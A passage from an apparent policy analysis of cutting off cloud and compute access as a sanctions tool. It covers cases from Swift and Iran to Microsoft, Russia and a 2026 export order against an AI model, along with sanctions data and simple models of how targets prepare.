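Dutch depositors and taxpayers had little to do with the war. The deposit guarantee scheme, which Dutch banks fund, paid out €641 million within a month, according to DNB's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024). Sebastiaan Bennink, an Amsterdam sanctions lawyer, told GTR that Amsterdam Trade Bank's bankruptcy would not hurt the Russian government much.

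### American clouds leave Russia

American cloud companies withdrew from Russia far more slowly than they cut off ATB. In March 2022 Amazon stopped accepting new AWS customers from Russia and Belarus, and Microsoft suspended new sales. GeekWire reported that existing AWS customers kept their service. The companies largely made these decisions themselves.

A legal ban followed in December 2023, when the EU prohibited the supply of enterprise and design software, including cloud versions, to companies registered in Russia. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft suspends access to cloud services for Russian companies* quotes a letter in which Microsoft warned customers that after 20 March 2024 they would lose its products "or any data stored in them". Microsoft then reportedly postponed the cutoff. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024)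 reports that rolling shutdowns of corporate accounts began only in July, while individual users kept their access. This was 28 months after the first restrictions.

Russian companies had plenty of time to move, and the Russian software distributor Softline was offering to migrate them to other services, including its own. Finding hardware was harder. In March 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported that the country might run out of data storage within about two months, and that officials were considering taking over equipment that foreign companies had left behind. There was no general collapse, and Russian buyers imported servers through third countries at extra cost. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end AI servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million.

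Russia never ran on American clouds, so it is a poor test of what a cutoff would do to a country that does. S&P Global reported that Amazon had no data centres in Russia and a policy of not serving its government, and that the largest AWS customers there were companies headquartered elsewhere. A cutoff would be much harder on a European ministry that runs its email, records and payments on Microsoft's cloud.

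### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In the next case, a provider acted against a powerful customer, though the customer apparently acted first. This is not a cutoff in the sense used here, because no government ordered the provider to act.

In articles starting on 6 August 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. After a review, Microsoft announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity.

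According to the Guardian's sources, the unit had already moved the archive, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither company nor the military confirmed this. It is technically plausible. On a connection of 100 gigabits per second:

8,000 × 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or a little over a week

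If the reports are right, Microsoft's seven-week review gave the customer far more time than it needed to move its files. The customer did lose Microsoft's AI services, which it could not take with it. Microsoft could hardly have acted in a day, because it was investigating an allegation against a major customer and had promised not to open that customer's files. A sender that has to persuade a provider with evidence, and cannot order it to act, should expect a similar delay.

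### MBaer and the proposed rule

In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from keeping accounts for MBaer, a private bank in Zurich. Without such accounts a foreign bank can hardly handle dollars. MBaer gave up the next day, and the Treasury never finished the rule. Chavez uses the case to show how strong American pressure can be.

The bank was already in deep trouble, however. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had opened proceedings in 2024 and concluded that MBaer had helped clients get around asset freezes (FINMA, 2026). It withdrew the bank's licence on 6 February, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*. MBaer appealed, and a Swiss court stopped FINMA from closing the bank in the meantime. The American proposal came on 26 February. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal and went into liquidation, with CHF 4.9 billion in client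 assets and just over 60 employees.

Given the timing, the proposal very likely ended the bank's resistance, but this does not show that a proposal would have closed a bank in good standing with its own regulator.

Two earlier cases are further evidence that a proposal alone can harm a bank. In March 2015 the Treasury proposed the same measure against Banca Privada d'Andorra, and Andorra's government took over the bank before there was a final rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *DC Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Challenge to FinCEN Section 311 Finding*. In February 2018 the Treasury proposed it against ABLV, then one of Latvia's largest banks. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail. Banks depend on the confidence of depositors and other banks, who react before a public consultation ends.

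### The cases side by side

The last three rows cover the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Nayara Energy and Anthropic's Fable 5.

| Case | Trigger, and who decided | Notice and time to effect | Breadth | Workaround | Did service return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift and Iran, 2012 | EU ban; member states | Two days | About 30 listed banks | Gold, cash, barter | Mostly, in 2016, after the nuclear agreement |
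| Swift and Iran, 2018 | American threat; Swift | Less than a week | Some Iranian banks | Search for other payment systems | No reconnection reported |
| Adobe, 2019 | US freeze on Venezuela's government; Adobe | About three weeks | All individual accounts in the country | Little needed | Yes, under a US licence |
| ATB, 2022 | US and UK listings; banks and suppliers | Eight days for Microsoft | The whole bank | None found in time | Only the data, by court order |
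| Clouds in Russia, 2022–24 | Invasion, then EU ban; providers, then member states | Weeks for new sales, 28 months for Microsoft's existing corporate customers | Business customers | Russian clouds, imported servers | No |
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Press reports; Microsoft | Seven weeks | Some services of one unit | Data reportedly moved first | None reported |
| MBaer, 2026 | Swiss licence withdrawal and US proposal; the bank gave up | One day after the proposal | The whole bank | None | No |
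| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US listing; who disconnected him is disputed | Within about three months | One email account | A Swiss email service | None reported |
| Nayara, 2025 | EU listing; Microsoft | Days | One company's office software | An Indian email service | Yes, within two weeks |
| Fable 5, 2026 | US export order; Commerce Department | Hours | All users worldwide | Older models | Yes, after 19 days |

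The cases in the table reached the newspapers, often because something went wrong. If a provider closed the right account on time and without publicity, the case would probably not appear, so the table makes cutoffs look clumsier than they usually are.

### What the sanctions data count

Political scientists have much larger samples, though mostly of trade and financial sanctions.

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, is the best-known collection of sanctions cases. It covers 204 attempts, nearly all from the twentieth century. They scored each attempt from 1 to 4 on both how far the sender got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9. By this measure, 34 per cent of attempts succeeded. The rate was 51 per cent when the sender wanted a modest change of policy and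 21 per cent when it wanted to stop a military adventure.

Robert Pape thought even these figures were too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of force, not sanctions, had decided 18 of the others. Hufbauer and his co-authors disputed his narrower definition of sanctions. The gap between 34 per cent and under 5 per cent depends in large part on how much credit sanctions deserve when a government uses several kinds of pressure at once. The same problem makes it hard to judge the role of sanctions in Iran's nuclear agreement.

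The Global Sanctions Data Base is broader. Its first release covered 729 sanctions imposed between 1950 and 2016. Its success ratings rely mainly on official statements, which may overstate success because governments like to report that their policies worked. Even so, the success rate fell from 35 to 40 per cent in the decade after 1985 to under 20 per cent by 2016, according to the historian Nicholas Mulder in *The Economic Weapon* (2022).

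These figures are weak evidence about threats, which matter more for a power held in reserve. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data, which Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi updated in 2014, include threats and cover 1,412 disputes between 1945 and 2005. In roughly 60 per cent of these, the sender went on to impose some sanction. Scholars have no single accepted success rate for threats, partly because many disputes end in negotiated settlements that they can count as successes or failures.

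In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner studied American pressure over trade, labour rights and the environment. He found that the United States won larger concessions in disputes that ended at the threat stage than in those where it imposed sanctions. He attributed this to selection, because a target that would give in to sanctions has good reason to give in earlier and avoid the damage. Governments therefore mostly impose sanctions on stubborn targets.

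Suppose a government threatens 100 targets with sanctions and 40 give way. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 20 of those give way. A study of imposed sanctions alone would find a success rate of 33 per cent, although the policy as a whole worked in 60 per cent of cases.

But selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Governments make threats where they expect them to work, and a threat that an official made in private and then dropped may never enter the data. Many of the recorded disputes are also trade quarrels between friendly countries, where the target gives up little by conceding. None of these collections includes latent plans that nobody has mentioned to the target.

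The figures therefore fit some cutoffs better than others. If Washington threatened Denmark's cloud access to get its way over Greenland, it would be seeking a major concession from a government. The data cover such attempts, and their record is poor. If Washington wanted to stop a training run in Malaysia, it would not need a concession from anyone. The closest category in the 2007 book is sanctions meant to weaken a rival's military capacity, of which 9 out of 29 succeeded. The sample is small, and much of it comes from the world wars and the Cold War.

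### Caution, size and time

Providers often cut off more than the law required, or acted sooner than they had to. Adobe closed accounts that it could apparently have kept, and Microsoft left ATB well before the American transition period ended. Microsoft also seems to have gone further than required with Nayara, since it was able to restore the service without any change in the listing.

Microsoft dropped ATB in eight days, but it took four months longer than the EU's deadline to close its Russian corporate accounts. ATB was on a sanctions list by name, while the Russian customers fell under a general ban on certain products. Microsoft also had only one bank to disconnect in Amsterdam and many companies to disconnect in Russia. Amazon and Microsoft treated ATB's trustees differently, even though both were responding to the same American listing. A sender can reasonably expect a quick response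 when it names a single customer. It should be less sure of speed when it bans a category, and it can't count on precision in either case.

The size of the target matters even more. The two small banks did not survive, whereas Iran and Russia lost money and time but kept the policies they were sanctioned for. States have central banks, intelligence services and friendly neighbours to help them adapt, while a small firm may have a few weeks of cash and one supplier for each thing it needs. Nayara, a private company with a large refinery and the Indian government's sympathy, suffered little lasting damage to its software.

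In these cases, cutoffs hurt small targets most, but that helps the sender only if the small target is the one it needs to stop. ATB's failure achieved almost nothing for Washington or London because the bank was not making decisions about Ukraine.

Service usually came back quickly when the cutoff had gone further than the sender needed, within days or weeks in the Adobe, Nayara and Fable cases. When the sender intended the full cutoff, access stayed closed until the politics changed, which took almost four years for the Iranian banks. ATB was the exception because the licence it could have used took a month to arrive, which was too long for a bank to wait.

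### How far this carries over to compute

A customer that loses rented chips stops computing immediately, just as a bank that loses Swift stops receiving messages. The comparison weakens when they look for substitutes. Iran could pay for goods with gold because sellers care about a payment's value, not how it arrives. A developer has no such substitute for chips. It can use fewer or older ones, but the work takes longer.

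Russia's imports give a rough idea of how slowly a country under sanctions can replace compute. Each of the 1,111 servers normally holds eight AI chips, so that one channel delivered about 8,900 chips of roughly H100 quality in five months, or 1,780 a month. By total processing performance, ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips are worth about 82,000 H100s:

82,000 ÷ 1,780 per month ≈ 46 months, or nearly four years

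This is probably too pessimistic for ByteDance. Russia had other suppliers, and a Chinese company could also use domestic chips or rent from another provider. In a tight market, though, that much compute would be hard to replace quickly. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be much easier to replace. The usual relation between size and harm may therefore partly reverse for compute, because a small user needs only a small part of someone else's data centre.

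A compute customer also needs only one willing supplier, whereas ATB had to deal with hundreds of other banks, each of which could refuse. A single provider outside American control could therefore undo much of the cutoff. The customer would have to move its data and latest training checkpoint to that provider, and the Israeli unit's reported move suggests that a capable customer with a week's warning can do this.

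Providers may also be slower to cut off customers from compute than they were from software. Adobe gave up a few subscriptions in a small market, and Microsoft lost one Dutch bank as a customer. The ByteDance rental would bring in perhaps $0.95 billion a year, enough to justify paying lawyers to establish exactly what an order covers. An American provider would still obey an order that named ByteDance, but it would be less likely to drop ByteDance because of a rumour.

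The regional companies in between look more like banks. Many borrow heavily, and they depend on landlords and a steady supply of new chips. If Washington proposed to cut off such a company, its lenders might stop lending and its suppliers might stop shipping before any rule took effect, much as depositors fled ABLV and Nvidia dropped Megaspeed long before its listing. But while a bank's services stop when it fails, a failed compute company's creditors still have the chips and will want to rent them out.

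## Costs to the sender and the target's incentive to act first

A sender deciding whether a cutoff is worth its cost and a target deciding whether to prepare for one each have to guess what the other will do. A target that expects a cutoff will prepare, which makes the cutoff less harmful and gives the sender less reason to order it.

The sender gains from a cutoff only if

q × B > R + A + T

where B is the benefit of a cutoff that works, q is the chance that it works, R is lost revenue, A is harm to allies and partners, and T is the cost of retaliation. The sender pays most of these costs even if the cutoff fails. Suppose the first five of the six conditions for a successful cutoff each have a probability of 0.8 and are independent. Then q is about 0.33, and a cutoff worth 100 justifies costs of no more than 33. These values are illustrative, as are those in the calculations on preparing,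 waiting and promising that follow.

### Revenue and partners

The revenue at stake differs greatly between targets. Renting 36,000 Blackwell chips to ByteDance would bring in about $0.95 billion a year, but most of that would go to a regional company. Cutting off European customers would cost American companies far more. The United States ran a services trade surplus of nearly $123 billion with the EU in 2023, according to CSIS. Cloud services account for only part of that surplus, but customers that had lost one American service might reconsider the others.

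The EU could also retaliate under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which would let it tax American technology companies heavily or restrict energy imports. The European Commission would have to propose this, and at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 per cent of the population, would have to agree. The EU had never used the instrument when CSIS wrote in 2025. The Netherlands could also ban exports from ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. A ban would hurt European industry too, so Washington might doubt the threat for the same reasons that Europeans doubt an American cutoff.

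Malaysia illustrates the harm to partners. It attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). On 13 November, three days before BIS released its remote-access rule, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports. A smuggling investigation and talk of new American controls had caused the delays. The bankers' figure is rough, and the stalled loans may still go through. But Malaysia was already suffering some of the harm before Washington had ordered anything, and Washington needs Malaysia's help to enforce the rule.

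A sender can reduce some of these costs by pressuring companies instead of their governments. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare the two approaches in a June 2026 paper. A company deciding whether to comply weighs only its own loss, which may be much smaller than the value of its compliance to the sender. Indosat might drop one customer, INF Tech, to keep buying Nvidia chips, while Indonesia's government would probably want something larger in return. But a government can influence local companies that the sender cannot reach, as Malaysia did when it told the operators of 117 data-centre projects not to deal with Megaspeed.

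### Retaliation and the Affiliates Rule

The best recent test of retaliation is the US Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, alone or together. In October China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. The controls also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), much as American rules cover many chips made abroad. Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet manufacturing at 93 per cent, and says that American tariffs, as well as the Affiliates Rule, helped to provoke the Chinese controls.

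Both governments backed down within six weeks. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), and China paused its October controls for a year. BIS estimated that the suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications. This figure understates the rule's effect, because many companies would have given up a sale without applying. Even so, Washington had probably expected a much milder response to a rule about subsidiaries than a threat to its supply of magnets.

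Under BIS's suspension of the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which BIS published on 9 November, extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls the same day, also to 10 January, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The Affiliates Rule was therefore still suspended when BIS listed Megaspeed two weeks later.

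A week after the extension, BIS released the remote-access rule. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But when the rule took effect on 19 November, Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. Five days later, China extended another concession, keeping its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until 27 January (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). By early December, China appears not to have taken any countermeasure on the scale of those in October 2025.

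Beijing may have reacted more mildly this time because the remote-access rule affects fewer companies and allows time to apply for licences for existing rentals. Beijing also wants Chinese developers to use Chinese chips, so losing rented American ones does less damage to its plans. Or it may be waiting for 10 January, when it can retaliate by letting its pause on rare-earth controls expire.

A sender can therefore impose a narrow measure on China without losing a truce, at least for a few weeks. A cutoff in a grave crisis would have to be broad and sudden, which makes the Affiliates Rule the closer precedent. Global Rift notes that China never suspended its April 2025 licence requirement for seven other rare earths, so its officials could also respond without an announcement by processing applications more slowly.

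The United States, as a target of rare-earth restrictions, has also taken steps to prepare. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

### When preparing pays

Let p be the chance of a cutoff, L the target's loss if it is unprepared, M its loss if it is prepared, and H the cost of preparing. An unprepared target expects to lose pL. A prepared one expects to lose H + pM. Preparing pays when

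p(L − M) > H

With L = 100, M = 30 and H = 14, the target prepares once p is higher than 14 ÷ 70 = 0.2.

A target can choose between several kinds of preparation, and the cheap ones pay at a much lower risk. For a developer that trains models on rented chips, the choices might look like this:

| Preparation | Cost (H) | Loss if cut off (M) | Pays once p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy checkpoints to another country every day | 1 | 80 | 0.05 |
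| Reserve capacity with a second provider | 14 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Buy chips that the sender doesn't control | 45 | 10 | 0.50 |

A developer that thinks a cutoff is unlikely will still copy its checkpoints. A sender should therefore expect even a careless target to keep most of what it has already computed.

The target's incentive to act first depends on its own estimate of p, which can rise even if the sender's plans don't change. In June 2026 the order against Anthropic cut off businesses and governments in allied countries from AI models, although Washington had not meant to threaten any of them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that the order turned a theoretical dependency risk into a demonstrated one.

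Suppose the sender gains exactly what the target loses, and a cutoff costs the sender 40. The sender then gains a net 60 from cutting off an unprepared target but loses a net 10 if the target is prepared, so a sensible sender wouldn't cut off a prepared target. Visible preparation can therefore prevent the cutoff, in which case the target bears only the 14 for preparing and not the further 30 from a cutoff. That lowers the threshold for preparing from 0.2 to 0.14. Secret preparation doesn't have this effect, so a target that mainly wants to deter a cutoff has reason to publicize its preparations.

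A sender that wants to stop a training run benefits if the target thinks a cutoff is unlikely. A sender that wants a concession needs the target to think a cutoff is likely, and it needs the concession quickly, because a target that spends several years expecting a cutoff has time to finish preparing for it.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks concentrate power in a few hubs, and that states with authority over a hub can use it to collect information or to deny others access. These two uses conflict for rented compute. American intelligence agencies may learn something from a Chinese developer's use of an American cloud, but not after Washington has cut the developer off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, adds that the bargaining advantage exists within a "contained system". A target prepares for a cutoff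 largely by finding a way out of that system.

Drezner's earlier book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that a sender is more willing to coerce an adversary than an ally, but that an adversary concedes less. An adversary expects more disputes with the sender, and any concession would weaken it in the next one. An ally expects fewer disputes, so it concedes more readily. If this is right, Washington would be most willing to cut off Chinese developers, who have the strongest reason to prepare. It would gain more concessions by threatening a European government, but doing so would damage an alliance.

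*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how target countries prepare for coercion. In the model, a dominant country's power comes from the lack of good substitutes for what it supplies. Other countries protect themselves by reducing their dependence, but when each does so separately, they break up the world economy more than they need to. The paper also finds that power rises disproportionately as one country comes close to controlling the whole supply, so a little diversification can add a lot of security. As a simple illustration, if a country reduces the share of its compute that comes from the sender from 95 to 85 per cent, a cutoff leaves it with 15 per cent instead of 5, three times as much. Reducing the share from 55 to 45 per cent raises what is left from 45 to 55 per cent, an increase of only about a fifth.

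The model's estimates cover trade and finance, where American power rests mainly on financial services, and may not apply to compute. A ministry can probably keep essential records and payments going on 15 per cent of its former computing capacity, but a developer with 15 per cent of its chips would need more than six times as long to finish a training run.

### What waiting costs the sender

A lever that the sender holds in reserve loses value as the target prepares. Suppose that the target's dependence falls by 20 per cent a year, that a cutoff today would be worth 100 in a crisis, and that there is a 30 per cent chance of a crisis in three years' time. Then holding the lever in reserve is worth

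100 × 0.8³ × 0.3 ≈ 15

Using the lever now is better than waiting if it would bring more than 15. The value of waiting depends somewhat on when the crisis comes. If the same risk is spread over the three years, at 10 per cent a year, waiting is worth about 20.

The sender's own costs change the comparison. If a cutoff costs 40 whenever the sender orders it, holding it in reserve is worth only 0.3 × (51 − 40), or about 3. A cutoff now also costs 40, so it would have to bring at least 43 to be better than waiting. In calm times it may well bring less, because there is less to stop. The sender might then be right to wait, but the option it preserves would be worth very little. After just over four years of such decline, a cutoff would bring less than 40 even in a crisis, so the sender would have no reason to order one.

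James Fearon described a more dangerous form of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that is losing power may attack now, even if both sides would prefer a settlement, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its growing strength later. Similarly, a sender that is losing control over compute has a reason to cut the target off now instead of waiting for a crisis. A target that understands this will prepare sooner, which weakens the sender's control further.

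The 20 per cent is the least reliable number in the calculation, and for some targets dependence may be rising instead of falling. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) reports that European providers' share of the European cloud market has fallen steadily over the past decade to about 15 per cent. For most of that time, Europe was becoming more dependent. If dependence grew by 10 per cent a year, the reserve would be worth about 40 before costs, and the sender would do better to say nothing and wait.

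### Whether the lever works only once

Tan argues that Washington should hold cloud controls in reserve, because imposing them too early would give up future leverage for a small gain and lead Beijing to speed up its effort to make its own chips.

A cutoff loses its surprise once used, because a company that has lost access to its chips overnight will never again keep its only checkpoint with the same provider. Long contracts prolong the loss of leverage. If a developer signs with a non-American supplier for five years, the United States can't cut it off in a crisis during that time. Other customers also learn from the case, as Europeans did from the sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

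That claim is too strong as a general rule. Swift disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, took many of them back in 2016 and suspended some again in 2018. The banks had returned because nothing else worked as well, and a developer might go back to American chips for the same reason. A threat can also be useful more than once. Washington secured access to rare earths partly by suspending the Affiliates Rule in 2025, and it could offer the same suspension again a year later. Tan himself suggests that a statute on remote access could help win concessions even if BIS never issued a rule under it.

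Cutting off compute probably works best the first time, and less well against targets that have had a chance to prepare. The November 2026 rule has made a cutoff somewhat less effective, because large Chinese renters now know which arrangements Washington objects to.

### Europe's preparations

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, citing American access to European data and the risk that American sanctions could interrupt service. Propp describes four levels of assurance that providers would have to meet for sensitive government contracts, each including the requirements of the one before.

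| Level | What the provider must show | Commission's estimate of the share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company, which may be American-owned, keeps the data in the EU, and no foreign law makes the provider report software flaws to a foreign government before anyone exploits them | About 70% |
| 2 | No foreign country can get at the data or switch off the service | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign country or company controls the provider | Less than 10% |
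| 4 | No foreign country controls the components and products, and the service has the highest EU security certification | About 1% |

About 70 per cent of contracts would therefore need no protection against a cutoff. At the second level, whether a provider qualifies depends largely on what evidence officials accept. Propp notes that this level is difficult for American providers, because US law can compel them to hand over data or cut off a customer. The Commission might accept a local partner that could keep the service running for some months. Only the fourth level deals with components. If officials decide that US export rules amount to foreign control, a cloud that runs on Nvidia chips would fail to meet that level, but this would affect only one contract in a hundred.

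The act also lets an authority choose a provider below the required level if no adequate alternative exists. In 2023 the French data protection authority and courts concluded that only Microsoft could run the Health Data Hub, which stores French residents' health records. Another exception, to the third level, covers providers from countries that do not use sanctions to force companies to disrupt service. American providers would probably not qualify.

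The protected market may be too small to create strong European providers. The French cloud company OVHcloud has estimated that it needs 15 per cent of European public procurement closed to foreign competitors, but the third and fourth levels together come to at most about 11 per cent. The two figures may not be comparable, since a few large contracts could be worth more than many small ones.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text before any of this becomes law. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace the new rules would take effect in late 2029.

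Some public bodies have acted without waiting for a cutoff. France has decided to move the Health Data Hub to a French provider. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025. In March 2025, the Dutch parliament called on its government to replace American software and create a cloud under Dutch control. The Dutch government has also blocked an American company from buying the firm that runs the national identity system, though it cited access to data rather than the risk of a cutoff.

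These moves show that some European officials now put the probability of a cutoff, p, above their threshold for switching, at least for services that are cheap to replace, such as email. Nobody has moved a large AI training programme from American to European chips, because no comparable European chips exist.

### China's substitution and stockpiling

China began preparing for a cutoff earlier and has more reason to continue. In May 2020 Washington barred foreign chipmakers that used American technology from making Huawei-designed chips, but gave them 120 days to complete existing orders. Huawei used that time to stockpile chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its best ones. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of them for delivery in 2024. Two months later, as the buyers had feared,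 Washington banned the sale of those chips to China, before much of the order could be delivered.

A renter cannot stockpile computing time, because each rented hour expires whether or not it is used. It can store only data, finished models and chips it owns. A developer that fears a cutoff therefore has to buy chips or spread its rentals, and American export controls make buying chips difficult for a Chinese company.

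Tan writes that Beijing has required Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips, has shown little enthusiasm for Washington's offer of Nvidia's H200, and has reportedly considered restricting chip imports itself. He thinks American leverage is declining as a result. In his view, remote access to the best American chips has also weakened that leverage, because it makes Beijing feel less dependent on buying them.

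### Why replacement is slow

The supply of Chinese chips limits how fast this can go. In June 2025 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance of roughly 12,800, against 36,000 for a B200. Replacing the Blackwell chips that ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia would take

36,000 × 36,000 ÷ 12,800 ≈ 101,000 chips

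or half of that year's output for one rental by one company. Production has presumably grown since, but so has demand. Tan says that Chinese suppliers face a severe shortage of chips for export, so foreign data centres can't easily switch to them either.

The substitutes also contain foreign parts. When analysts took apart a Huawei 910C in 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. European clouds mostly use American processors, and Propp points out that even OVHcloud complies with American demands for data, because it does business in the United States. It may well also comply with an American order to cut off access to compute.

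Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could achieve full independence in AI. They say that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier models, and that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, the cost would grow by a factor of 8 to 43 over three years. A government that set aside enough money today to train a leading model would be far behind by the time it had built the data centre.

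They recommend cheaper forms of protection, such as running existing models on domestic machines and keeping openly available models in reserve. This works better than many people assume. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open model, in July 2026. In British and American government tests, it completed about half of a simulated attack on a company's network on average, while the leading American models completed nearly nine-tenths. On a harder test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times. A country that lost access to American models could switch to something like Kimi K3 within days, but it would then depend on China for the next version.

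The cost of preparing varies widely with what the target wants to protect. A ministry can protect its email at moderate cost, and a company that only runs already trained models can keep copies of open ones. Only developers that train the largest models have no good substitute for American chips, and they are also the targets Washington would most want to stop. Washington's leverage over these developers is declining more slowly than 20 per cent a year would suggest, unless Chinese chip production grows faster than their needs.

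### Promises not to cut

If targets weaken a sender's leverage by preparing for a cutoff, the sender might preserve more of it by promising some customers not to cut them off. Clayton and colleagues reach this conclusion in their model, where a dominant country can gain by committing to limit coercion because other countries then stay in its network and its power lasts longer.

A promise of this kind seems to weaken any threat, but a threat also needs a promise in order to work. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to hurt someone who disobeys is useless unless it comes with an assurance that obedience will be safe. Suppose a target thinks the chance of a cutoff is 0.8 if it defies the sender and 0.6 if it gives in. With L = 100, giving in saves it only

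(0.8 − 0.6) × 100 = 20

so it will refuse any demand that costs it more than 20. If a believable promise lowers the second figure to 0.1, giving in saves it 70. The target also has much less reason to prepare, because 0.1 is below the threshold of 0.2.

A promise to one customer need not weaken the threat to another. The United States could guarantee that European ministries will keep their cloud services and still cut off a Chinese developer in Malaysia. It would lose the option of threatening Denmark over Greenland, but that option may already do it more harm than good, since each such quarrel gives Europeans another reason to stop using American providers.

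The US government could offer this kind of assurance by limiting its own powers, and Chavez stresses that timing matters. The EU is still writing its rules, and its largest investments are only planned. An assurance now could influence both, but one offered after Europe has built its own systems would change little. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access.

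Congress could set a binding limit on cutoffs by exempting allied governments' everyday cloud services from emergency sanctions, as IEEPA already does for informational materials. It could instead require several months' notice before any cutoff of an ally, which would give diplomats time to settle the dispute and customers time to move. Either would be hard for a president to undo alone. A treaty that promised compensation would be weaker, because a president could decide that a cutoff was worth the money. None of these would fully reassure a customer, since Congress can repeal a law and a president can try to stretch a national security exception.

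The "ironclad" promise of chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates is much weaker. It depends on security terms, and Washington judges whether the Emiratis have kept them. G42's exemption from licensing also expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. The security terms are reasonable from the American side, because without them G42 could rent chips to Chinese developers without risking its supply. But because Washington can end the promise on its own judgement, the Emiratis are nearly as exposed as they were before it.

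The UAE has other reasons to expect the chips to keep coming. In March 2025 it pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and it can slow that investment if deliveries stop. It could also keep running the chips already in Abu Dhabi. These two options probably protect the Emiratis better than the word "ironclad" does, and they make an American threat to the campus less believable.

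A European ministry has neither kind of protection, because it has no investment in the United States that it could hold back, and the machines it depends on run software that Microsoft or Amazon controls. It would gain the most from a binding American promise not to cut off access. Washington would also give up the least by making that promise to a ministry, because it has little to gain from cutting off a ministry's email. Washington would not want to make the same promise to Chinese developers, and they would not believe it, so they will keep preparing for a cutoff whatever Washington says.
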